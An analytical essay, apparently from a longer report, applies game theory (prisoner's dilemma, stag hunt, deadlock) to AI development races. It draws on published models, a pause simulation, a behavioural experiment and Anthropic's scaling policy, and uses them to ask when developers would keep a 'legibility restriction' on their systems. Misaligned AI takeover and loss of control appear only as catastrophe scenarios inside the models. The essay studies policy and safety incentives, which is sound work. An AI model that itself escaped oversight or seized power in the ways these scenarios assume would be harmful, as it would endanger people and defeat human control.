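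This outcome depends on *c* being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already accelerating adds no danger by joining in, so in this model accelerating is always the best reply to acceleration, and restraint can never be dominant. With *c* fixed, Abraham and colleagues find chicken possible only under conditions they consider unrealistic, including that the slower country is more likely to arrive first. They list the fixed cost among their model's limitations, and letting it rise when both countries accelerate is enough to produce chicken. If *c* were 10 for each country when one accelerates and 30 when both do, the example above would give T = 75, R = 70, S = 45 and P = 40.

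The model also assumes that the two countries see the same dangers. If they do not, agreement can fail even when only one of them thinks the danger is small. If one country put *c* at 10 and the other put it at 20, the first would accelerate whatever it expected the second to do. The second would prefer mutual restraint and would keep to it if the first did, but if it knew the first would accelerate, it would accelerate too.

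In a second version, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and each country earns something from its ordinary AI in every round until then. A capability cost from keeping plans legible would reduce those earnings as well as the chance of winning. Suppose each round has a 90 per cent chance of passing without AGI, which gives nine rounds of ordinary earnings on average, and a lone accelerator earns 1 more per round than it would under mutual restraint. If both countries choose a path at the start and stick to it, restraint is stable only if *c* exceeds 15 + 9 = 24, instead of 15. A longer expected wait for AGI would raise this threshold further.

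*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding AI "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Adding cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation is the same kind of change as raising *c*, and could create conditions for cooperation.

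### If a disaster is far worse than losing

In the illustrative model, a disaster is no worse for a developer than losing the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this assumption is badly wrong for superintelligence and makes agreement look much harder than it is.

The post models the choice of whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither side builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that builds it and keeps control gains W, and the other side loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both get D, which is a large negative number. When both build, each has an equal chance of being first, and only the first system matters. With a probability *p* of losing control, building alone is worth (1 − *p*)W + *p*D. This is less than 0, the value of mutual restraint, when

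*p* > W/(W + |D|).

If losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, restraint is stable only if the chance of losing control is above 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if losing control would be nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* partly answers Hunter Ash, whom it quotes. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a state can build weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival secretly built AGI and kept control of it, a state could not retaliate, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post replies that this figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good.

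But Ash's worry about secrecy still applies after the correction. In the stag hunt that the post describes, a side should restrain only if its confidence that the other will do the same is above (1 − *p*)W/(*p*|D|). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and the chance of doom is 11 per cent, each side would have to be 90 per cent sure that the other was complying. If the chance of doom is 20 per cent, the required confidence drops to 44 per cent. So when the chance of doom is just above the threshold, restraint is stable in principle, but very little doubt about the other side is enough to end it. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part. It also quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable around the time of superintelligence, because breaking out of it would be too easy and being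 a few months behind might mean being behind for good.

A commenter also questioned how small W is. Winning could mean directing the resources of the reachable universe, and fast progress might let the individuals making the decision live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author answered that most government decision-makers do not think about life extension, but the heads of AI companies might well do so. If they do, a company could be in a prisoner's dilemma while its government was in a stag hunt.

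The formula needs adjusting for a legibility restriction, because a developer that keeps its systems readable is still in the race. If an unrestricted developer is three times as strong, it wins three times in four instead of every time. With doom still nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. But making systems unreadable is presumably less likely to end in catastrophe than building superintelligence, so the risk may not reach even the lower threshold.

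### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in three changes

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at a stag hunt without using a formula. They start with the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0) and change one at a time.

They first lower P, the payoff when both race, from 2 to 1. They describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

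- misaligned systems take over
- whoever controls an aligned system misuses it
- a state goes to war to stop its rival from getting AGI
- repeated disruption causes societies to break down
- people gradually hand over power to AI

Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the first of these. They also argue that racing weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, and tests that reveal a danger are of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping.

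These arguments make mutual racing look worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. T and R haven't changed, so a country that expects its rival to hold back still prefers T to R. A country that expects its rival to race still prefers 1 to 0.

The second change lowers T from 4 to 3. Advocates of racing expect the winner to get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough. A developer might need to be far ahead, and its rivals could prevent this by stealing its models or attacking its data centres. T and R are now equal, so a country that is sure its rival won't race neither gains nor loses by racing itself, which makes this a fragile basis for an agreement.

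Finally, they raise R from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks and that cooperation might make war less likely. The order becomes R, T, P, S, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the numbers are taken literally, each side would need to be only one third sure that the other will cooperate in order to cooperate itself.

The argument depends most on the last change, which is also the easiest to dispute. Part of the higher R comes from joint safety research, verification and enforceable rules. An advocate of racing can reply that this counts the benefits of a working agreement before anyone has shown that rivals could reach one. The argument would have been stronger if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had also applied their list of risks to T. Most of those catastrophes could happen even if only one country raced, and a lower T would make restraint more stable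 even if cooperation brought no extra benefits.

Their doubts about a decisive advantage apply to legibility too. A developer that drops the restriction may get a stronger system but barely improve its chance of winning, because rivals can copy the system or its customers care more about price. In the illustrative model, *m* affects the choice only through the increase in the chance of winning.

### Payoffs that leave the disaster out

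The opposite conclusion follows if rivals don't count disasters at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the geopolitical AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country wants to maximise

its own capability − ψ × its rival's capability,

where ψ (psi) is a positive number that measures how much the country minds its rival being strong. Time spent on alignment slows the growth of capability, so each country reduces it to the minimum it can get away with. The economists justify leaving misalignment out of the formula by saying that the danger of being dominated is immediate, while the danger from misalignment lies in the future.

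If a restrained country has capability 1 and an unrestrained one has *m*, defecting raises a country's score by *m* − 1 whatever the other does. Defecting is therefore dominant if restraint reduces capability at all. But a prisoner's dilemma also requires both sides to prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Mutual restraint is worth 1 − ψ to each country, and mutual defection is worth *m*(1 − ψ). Mutual restraint is better only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning that each country minds a unit of its rival's capability more than it values a unit of its own. Catalini and colleagues assume only that ψ is above zero.

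When ψ is between 0 and 1, the order is T, P, R, S, which game theorists call a *deadlock*. Both sides defect, and both prefer this to mutual restraint, since each values its own progress more than it minds the other's. Someone outside the game who cares about misalignment may still think the result is terrible, but the problem then is that the players ignore the danger, and helping them trust each other would not solve it.

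Deadlock can turn into a dilemma once players face the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with payoffs of 2.4 for playing unsafe alone, 2 for mutual unsafe play, 1 for mutual safe play and 0.6 for playing safe alone. In a single round, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. But unsafe play builds up a risk over the whole race, and if the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent, two players who are always safe end up with more on average than two who are always unsafe. In each round, though, unsafe play still gives a player a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other does.

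The illustrative model assumes that the prize is worth the same however the winner reaches it, which rules out deadlock. But unreadable systems might increase the prize, for example by producing better medicines or cheaper software. With *p*₂ at 0.3, a prize about 43 per cent larger would make mutual defection as good as mutual restraint for both developers. Some of the good plans that reviewers reject as incomprehensible would have benefited everyone, and if that benefit were large enough, the developers would have no shared interest in the restriction.

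Those who see the game as a stag hunt reply mainly that the players do take the danger seriously, or would if they understood it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, and that several heads of leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. Like Katzke and Futerman's argument about superintelligence, this reply is much less persuasive for systems whose failures would be damaging but survivable.

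### If the rival will go ahead anyway

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a race that has already begun may not slow even if everyone takes the danger into account and the danger is enormous. In Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and the leader takes a prize V. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each player loses D, including the one that held back.

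Suppose, using invented values, that I = 10, V = 50, D = 300 and π = 0.8, and that the second player gets no share of the prize. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 − 10 = −30, and the follower's is −0.2 × 300 = −60. Both expect a net loss, but each would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from disaster, 60, appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Leading would still be better by 30 if D were ten times as large.

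Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy even though they expect a loss. With these numbers, the region runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 87.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. A larger D raises only the upper limit, so greater danger widens the region.

The pull to deploy first is stronger if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If the leader gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it also expects deploying first to reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth another 30. In this case a larger D does increase the pull. Similarly, a developer could drop its legibility restriction for the sake of safety if it trusted its own unreadable systems more than its rival's and thought it had to win.

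Tan contrasts this with RAND's result. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to accelerate, while Tan assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. The two models conflict less than they seem to, because the best reply to a defector in a stag hunt is also to defect. Tan's players compare leading with following, but can't compare either with a world in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to both of them in the example.

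So the disagreement is largely about whether mutual restraint is still possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, because they think no country is ever in that position. They argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and that a country may provoke the race it fears by racing itself. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI, citing low government investment in cutting-edge systems, the movement of researchers between companies and countries, and the number of leading models that anyone could download.

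Tan's cancellation also holds only if the danger is the same whether or not the second player defects. In the illustrative model, a second defection raises the danger from 20 to 30 per cent, which is why a developer that loses little capability under the restriction keeps it even after its rival has dropped it. If the second defection added no danger, defecting would be the best reply to a defector at any *m* above 1.

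In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) warns against using AI developers' behavior to decide which game they are playing. She compares them to cities that are each hurrying to drag a huge wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies get one. Their hurry doesn't show that having the first horse is in anyone's interest, since nobody knows whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

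Developers that all dropped their legibility restrictions could be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt in which none of them trusted the others. They could also have misjudged the danger. A better test than observing that they defected would be to give one of them convincing evidence that its rivals were keeping the restriction. It would then restore its own restriction in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

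## How a front-runner's lead changes who defects

Real rivals are seldom equally strong, and the front-runner and the follower have different reasons to defect. Suppose that in the illustrative model the front-runner starts with strength 2 and the follower with strength 1. As before, dropping the legibility restriction multiplies a developer's strength by *m*, and a single defection brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize.

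### A front-runner twice as strong

While both keep the restriction, the front-runner wins two times in three and the follower one time in three. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.67 to the front-runner and 0.33 to the follower. Defecting alone is worth

- 0.8 × 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) to the front-runner
- 0.8 × *m*/(*m* + 2) to the follower

The front-runner keeps to mutual restraint up to *m* = 2.5, but the follower does so only up to 1.43. The limit for equals was 1.67. At *m* = 2, defecting would lower the front-runner's payoff from 0.67 to 0.64 and raise the follower's from 0.33 to 0.40.

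The front-runner has less to gain from defecting than the follower, because it is already likely to win. Doubling its strength would raise its chance of winning from 67 to 80 per cent, while doubling the follower's strength would raise the follower's chance from 33 to 50 per cent. The front-runner also has more to lose, because a disaster would destroy a prize it was probably going to get. A longer lead widens this difference in incentives.

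| Front-runner's starting strength (follower = 1) | Front-runner keeps to mutual restraint up to | Follower keeps to it up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *m* = 1.67 | *m* = 1.67 |
| 2 | *m* = 2.5 | *m* = 1.43 |
| 3 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 1.36 |
| 4 | any *m* | *m* = 1.33 |

A front-runner four times as strong as the follower wins 80 per cent of the time without defecting. Defecting carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, so the front-runner would gain nothing from it even if it were sure to win whenever disaster was avoided. The follower gains from defecting only if *m* is above a limit, which never falls below 1.25 however far behind the follower is. A developer with almost no chance of winning multiplies that chance by nearly *m* when it defects, but the risk of disaster reduces the result by a fifth, so it gains once 0.8 × *m* is more than 1.

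The follower's incentive to defect therefore limits any agreement. If *m* is between 1.43 and 2.5, the front-runner would honour a restriction that it expected its rival to honour, but the follower would break it. The front-runner could offer the follower something in return for restraint, such as access to its technology. At *m* = 2, the follower gains 0.07 by defecting. If mutual defection carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster, as before, the front-runner gets 0.67 from mutual restraint and only 0.47 from mutual defection, so it could transfer 0.10 to the follower and still be better off. The front-runner would have to owe the transfer even if it defected itself, because otherwise it might defect to avoid the obligation.

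These limits depend on both developers getting the same *m* and creating the same danger. If a stronger system would do more damage when it went wrong, the front-runner's defection would be more dangerous than the follower's, and the front-runner would have even less reason to defect.

### Restraining alone

A front-runner might keep its restriction after the follower drops its own, as long as it still has some of its lead. With starting strengths of 2 and 1, a restricted front-runner facing an unrestricted follower has a relative strength of 2 to *m*. It wins 57 per cent of the time at *m* = 1.5, 50 per cent at *m* = 2, where the follower's gain from dropping its restriction cancels the lead, and 40 per cent at *m* = 3.

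A front-runner that would keep some of its lead by restraining alone may still do better by defecting too, because that would restore its full lead. Restraining alone gives it 0.8 × 2/(2 + *m*), and defecting too gives it two thirds of the chance of no disaster. If mutual defection carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster, restraining alone is better only up to *m* = 1.43. With these numbers, the follower happens to start defecting at the same point, so the front-runner never restrains alone. Both restrain below 1.43 and both defect above it.

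The lead removes the trust problem that evenly matched rivals had in the stag hunt between 1.29 and 1.67. Up to 1.43, the front-runner restrains itself whatever it expects the follower to do, so the follower can rely on its restraint.

If a second defection adds more danger, the front-runner does hold out. With a 40 per cent chance of disaster when both defect, it prefers to restrain alone up to *m* = 2. Between 1.43 and 2, only the follower defects. At *m* = 1.7, the front-runner gets 0.43 by holding out and 0.40 by defecting too, both far below the 0.67 it would get from mutual restraint. The follower gets 0.37 when the front-runner holds out, slightly more than it would if both restrained.

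### How safe a front-runner can afford to be

A developer can choose partial restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

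A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the front-runner always wins, and the size of its lead determines how safely. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the front-runner's capability is 0.2 higher than the follower's. If the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can overtake it only by going below 0.2. Winning that way would be worth at most 0.2 to the follower, because its AI would probably cause a disaster. Letting the front-runner win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the follower has no reason to compete.

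If the front-runner were any safer than that, the follower would undercut it. The front-runner therefore settles on 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. In general, its safety level is

lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead in this example to 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 or more would let the front-runner take every precaution. The follower never builds anything in this equilibrium, and its own safety level has no direct effect. It makes the outcome dangerous only by being close enough to threaten the front-runner.

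μ sets the tradeoff between safety and performance. A team that gives up all its precautions adds one point to its score. Differences in capability usually outweigh that point when μ is large, but not when it is small. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public information, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if μ is 1 and 42 per cent if μ is 2. When μ is near zero, teams take no precautions. A small μ has much the same effect as a large *m* in the illustrative model, which makes the gain from defecting outweigh the lead.

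Knowing who is ahead can itself be harmful. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster in the first of those cases falls from 67 to 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues find that this ignorance is always the safest of the situations they compare, because teams can't respond to a close race if they can't tell that it is close. But the result concerns knowledge of capability, and they point out that keeping capability secret could make it harder to build trust or reach an agreement.

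### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, reaches a less comforting conclusion about large leads. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state's knowledge of the technology can rise from level 1 to level 3, with a fixed chance of moving up after every period. In each period, a state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a less capable version that it understands better. The last option resembles a legibility restriction because the state gives up performance for better understanding.

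The most capable version gives a state the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that hits both sides. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is again enmity. A disaster gives both −1, which is always worse than losing.

Stafford and colleagues compare a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. The follower at level 1 can build only one version, which it barely understands. A state at level 2 can get the same performance from a version it understands much better. A follower that catches up therefore gains a safer way to compete, and may use it.

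So the effect of closing the gap depends on what the follower would do while it was behind:

- If enmity is low or moderate, or the follower's simple version is unlikely to work, the follower waits. Catching up gives it a reason to compete, and the danger rises.
- If enmity is high and the simple version works fairly well, the follower gambles on it. Catching up makes the follower more careful, and the danger falls.

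A follower that gambles can also make the front-runner more reckless. If the front-runner deploys a more powerful version of its AI early, it may win before the follower causes a disaster. Even a front-runner that doesn't want the prize very much has this motive if it would rather take the risk itself than leave it to its rival.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, they vary the chance that a state's most capable version causes a disaster each time the state uses it. Below about 17 per cent, both states always use that version. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits while it is behind. Above 20 per cent, the front-runner waits as well, and if the follower catches up, both use the safer version. A safety improvement that lowered the figure from 21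 to 16 per cent would raise the overall risk, because it would lead both states to take chances they had been avoiding.

The same thing can happen with a legibility restriction. Suppose researchers find better ways to contain unreadable systems, which cuts the danger of a single defection in the 2-to-1 example from 20 to 10 per cent. The follower's limit then drops from *m* = 1.43 to 1.18. If *m* is 1.3, the follower used to keep the restriction and now drops it, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to at least 10 per cent. A large enough improvement would still reduce the danger overall.

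### Where the two models disagree

Both models imply that more enmity never makes a race safer, but they differ on the effect of a lead. When capabilities are public, a longer lead always makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model it can push a capable and hostile follower to gamble.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the race is decided. In the older model, the highest score wins for certain, so the front-runner can always choose a safety level at which the follower gives up. In the newer model, a follower that gambles has some chance of winning against almost any choice the front-runner makes, so the front-runner can't always discourage the gamble.

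The models also differ about what a follower gains by catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, extra capability doesn't make a given system safer, while in the newer model extra knowledge does. A developer that catches up by copying a rival's model may get its performance without the understanding behind it, in which case the older model would fit better. If it catches up by doing its own research, including research on how to review what its systems produce, it may be more willing to keep a legibility restriction than when it was behind.

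The two papers conflict less than they seem to on the tradeoff between safety and performance. Armstrong and colleagues vary how much a team gains by taking risks, and reducing that gain always helps. Stafford and colleagues vary how dangerous the risky option is, and reducing the danger can do harm by making the option more attractive. A developer deciding whether to drop a legibility restriction has to consider both, so a restriction that sacrifices less performance is good for stability, while making unreadable systems safer has mixed effects.

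Stafford and colleagues note that a third country could reduce the danger either by helping a frustrated follower catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the follower gives up. They warn against treating this as general advice and think reducing enmity between the rivals may work better. When there is more than one equilibrium, they describe the least dangerous, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one.

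### How long a front-runner can pause

A legibility restriction slows a developer down, and a pause is the most extreme slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates what happens when a leading country stops improving its AI while a follower carries on. The simulation covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first to the second.

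The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it also picks up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (10.6 per cent in the simulation) and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and in the end has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the time it needs to catch up is

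ln(1 + *u*)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A six-month lead can therefore last much longer than six months.

In Gan's simulation, a follower six months behind takes about 12 months to catch up with a leader that pauses alone, so a leader that pauses for longer than that is overtaken. Both figures are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used to work out how much diffusion they implied. If the follower relied only on its own research and had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

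Gan then compares the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI in several cases. In the cases that involve a pause, the computing that would have gone into making AI more capable goes into safety research instead.

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
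| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

For the same length of pause, the follower's cooperation reduces the danger by only two percentage points. Cooperation mainly lets the leader pause for longer. It also preserves the leader's position, since a leader that pauses alone for the full 12 months uses up its whole lead. In the simulation, that leader still finishes first after restarting, because it has been accumulating computing power and its research is much faster than the follower's, but a government might not want to rely on that.

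Most of the benefit of a pause comes from the safety research. If the leader pauses for 12 months but uses the spare computing power to serve customers instead of doing that research, the chance of catastrophe is 71 per cent, and the follower overtakes the leader.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the final milestone, for example because it stops the other. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, pausing alone does little to protect the leader. The chance of catastrophe is then 99 per cent when both race, 94 per cent after the leader pauses alone and 79 per cent after a joint pause of 24 months.

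The other assumptions are just as uncertain. Gan set up the simulation so that the leader's full-speed development alone would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, again following the AI Futures Project. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the countries do, and the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. With a slower 36-month development period, the best lone pause leaves a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 29 per cent.

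Slowing down can be worse than stopping, depending on when the slowing happens. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. For the leader alone, the rule lowers the chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but with the follower racing, it raises the overall chance from 80 to 97 per cent. The rule mostly slows the leader late in the process, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous stage. A legibility restriction might have a similar effect if it held the front-runner back more as AI systems improved.

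A leader could pause for longer if it protected its ideas. Halving the diffusion of those ideas extends the longest possible pause from 12 to 15.2 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 per cent. But even a joint pause slowly makes a lead less valuable, because both countries go on accumulating computing power, which a follower that broke the agreement could use to catch up faster. In the simulation, catching up would take the follower 12 months if it defected at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though the leader's advantage in capability stayed the same throughout.

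### An experiment on falling behind

The simulated follower races whatever the leader does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some evidence about what people do. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

Participants played in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The winner received a prize worth £2, but could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The risk of a setback rose with the number of times the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the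 group.

After the first round, players chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the group with a 10 per cent risk and 56 per cent of the time in each of the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90 per cent risk than with a 60 per cent risk, but found no difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't.

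The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced its odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, so being behind increased them. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the same analysis left out players' first choices (*p* = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

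A rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. When players had just chosen safe, seeing their rival choose unsafe multiplied the odds that they would choose unsafe next by about 1.8. This suggests that a follower's defection could spread to a front-runner that had been willing to hold back, though the researchers warn that their analysis doesn't isolate cause and effect.

The design also makes it hard to study the effect of a lead. All players started level, and a player could get ahead only by choosing unsafe more often than its opponent, so the leaders were often the people already most inclined to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a follower that gambled and still lost faced no penalty for gambling. A better test would give a randomly chosen player a head start and expose both players to the danger.

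### A promise that depends on being ahead

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made its commitment to delay depend on its lead over competitors. Under its earlier safety policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, the company had promised that, regardless of what competitors did, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

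Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with commitments tied to competitors. One applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one able to compress two years of recent AI progress into a single year) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

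Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

A second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can. A player in a stag hunt would likewise cooperate if the others did. The first commitment is closer to the behavior of the front-runner in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is as safe as its lead allows.

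Neither commitment to delay covers a close race against a competitor with weak protections, which is also the case where the illustrative model gives the least reason to expect restraint. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves both commitments unchanged, but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the commitments don't cover.

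The policy concerns catastrophic risk in general, and these commitments don't mention readable reasoning or comprehensible plans. A rival would find it hard to rely on a legibility restriction adopted on the same terms, because Anthropic decides whether its own lead is significant and admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. A delay also shortens the lead it depends on. In Gan's simulation, a front-runner that paused alone would be level with its rival after a year, and its promise to keep waiting would have lapsed some time before that.

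## How the stakes of falling behind change the choice

Losing the race can leave a company or a country worse off than before the race began, and a disaster can be far worse than losing. The analysis so far has assumed that the loser only misses out on the prize and that a disaster leaves both rivals with nothing.

### Adding the costs of defeat and disaster

Suppose that two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1, that the loser now suffers a cost L, and that a disaster costs each of them D. Under mutual restraint each has an even chance of winning, so

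R = (1 − L)/2.

A lone defector wins with probability *w* = *m*/(1 + *m*) if there is no disaster, so

T = (1 − *p*₁)[*w* − (1 − *w*)L] − *p*₁D.

Let *p*₁ be 0.2, as before, and let D be 1. If defeat does no harm (L = 0), R is 0.5 and T is 0.8*w* − 0.2. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as *w* is at most 0.875, so *m* can be as high as 7. If defeat is as bad as disaster (L = 1), R is 0 and T is 0.8(2*w* − 1) − 0.2. Then *w* can be at most 0.625, and the limit on *m* drops to 1.67.

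Fear of defeat weakens restraint. It doubles the value of each extra chance of winning, because winning now avoids a loss of 1 as well as bringing a gain of 1. Disaster also deters less, because a developer that keeps the restriction already has an even chance of ending up at −1.

For any L and D, mutual restraint is stable if

*w* − 1/2 ≤ *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × [1/2 + (D − L)/(1 + L)].

The last fraction compares how much worse disaster is than losing with how much better winning is than losing. If L equals D, the fraction is zero and the limit is 1.67, whether both are 0, 1 or 1,000. Higher stakes therefore don't make rivals more careful if losing and disaster become worse together.

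The next table keeps D at 1 and the chance of disaster after mutual defection at 30 per cent. The game is a stag hunt between the two limits and a prisoner's dilemma above the second.

| Cost of defeat (L) | Restraint is dominant up to | Mutual restraint is stable up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *m* = 2.20 | *m* = 7.00 |
| 0.5 | *m* = 1.53 | *m* = 2.43 |
| 1 | *m* = 1.29 | *m* = 1.67 |
| 2 | *m* = 1.09 | *m* = 1.18 |

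When *m* = 2, raising L from 0 to 1 changes the rivals' situation from one without conflict to a stag hunt, and then to a prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology and its dangers stay the same.

An agreement that guaranteed the loser part of the prize would reduce the incentive to deploy early. Tan calculates how large the loser's share must be for rivals to deploy AGI no earlier than they would if they were acting for their joint benefit. With the values used earlier for Tan's model (an investment of 10, a disaster cost of 300 and an 80 per cent chance of safety), the share is about 46 per cent. The loser would also have to believe in advance that the winner would hand it over.

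### What firms and states stand to lose

A firm that falls behind may lose its market and its investors' money, though its staff can usually find other jobs and its customers can buy from the winner. A disaster may not cost the firm much more than that, because a company can't lose more than everything it owns. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position, where a disaster only ends their profits. It notes that firms would find it easier to slow down together if they also counted some of the harm to society. If a firm would go bankrupt either way, its loss from falling behind (L) is close to its loss from a disaster (D), however many outsiders the disaster would hurt.

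A state has to count harm to its own population, which raises D. But it may also fear that a rival with superior AI could coerce or conquer it, which raises L. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a worry that advanced AI could neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. If Fearon is right, L is much smaller than governments fear, but they will still act on their own estimate of it.

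Unlike a firm, a government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A credible threat of attack would lower the payoff for defecting alone, but it would also make the technology race a possible cause of war.

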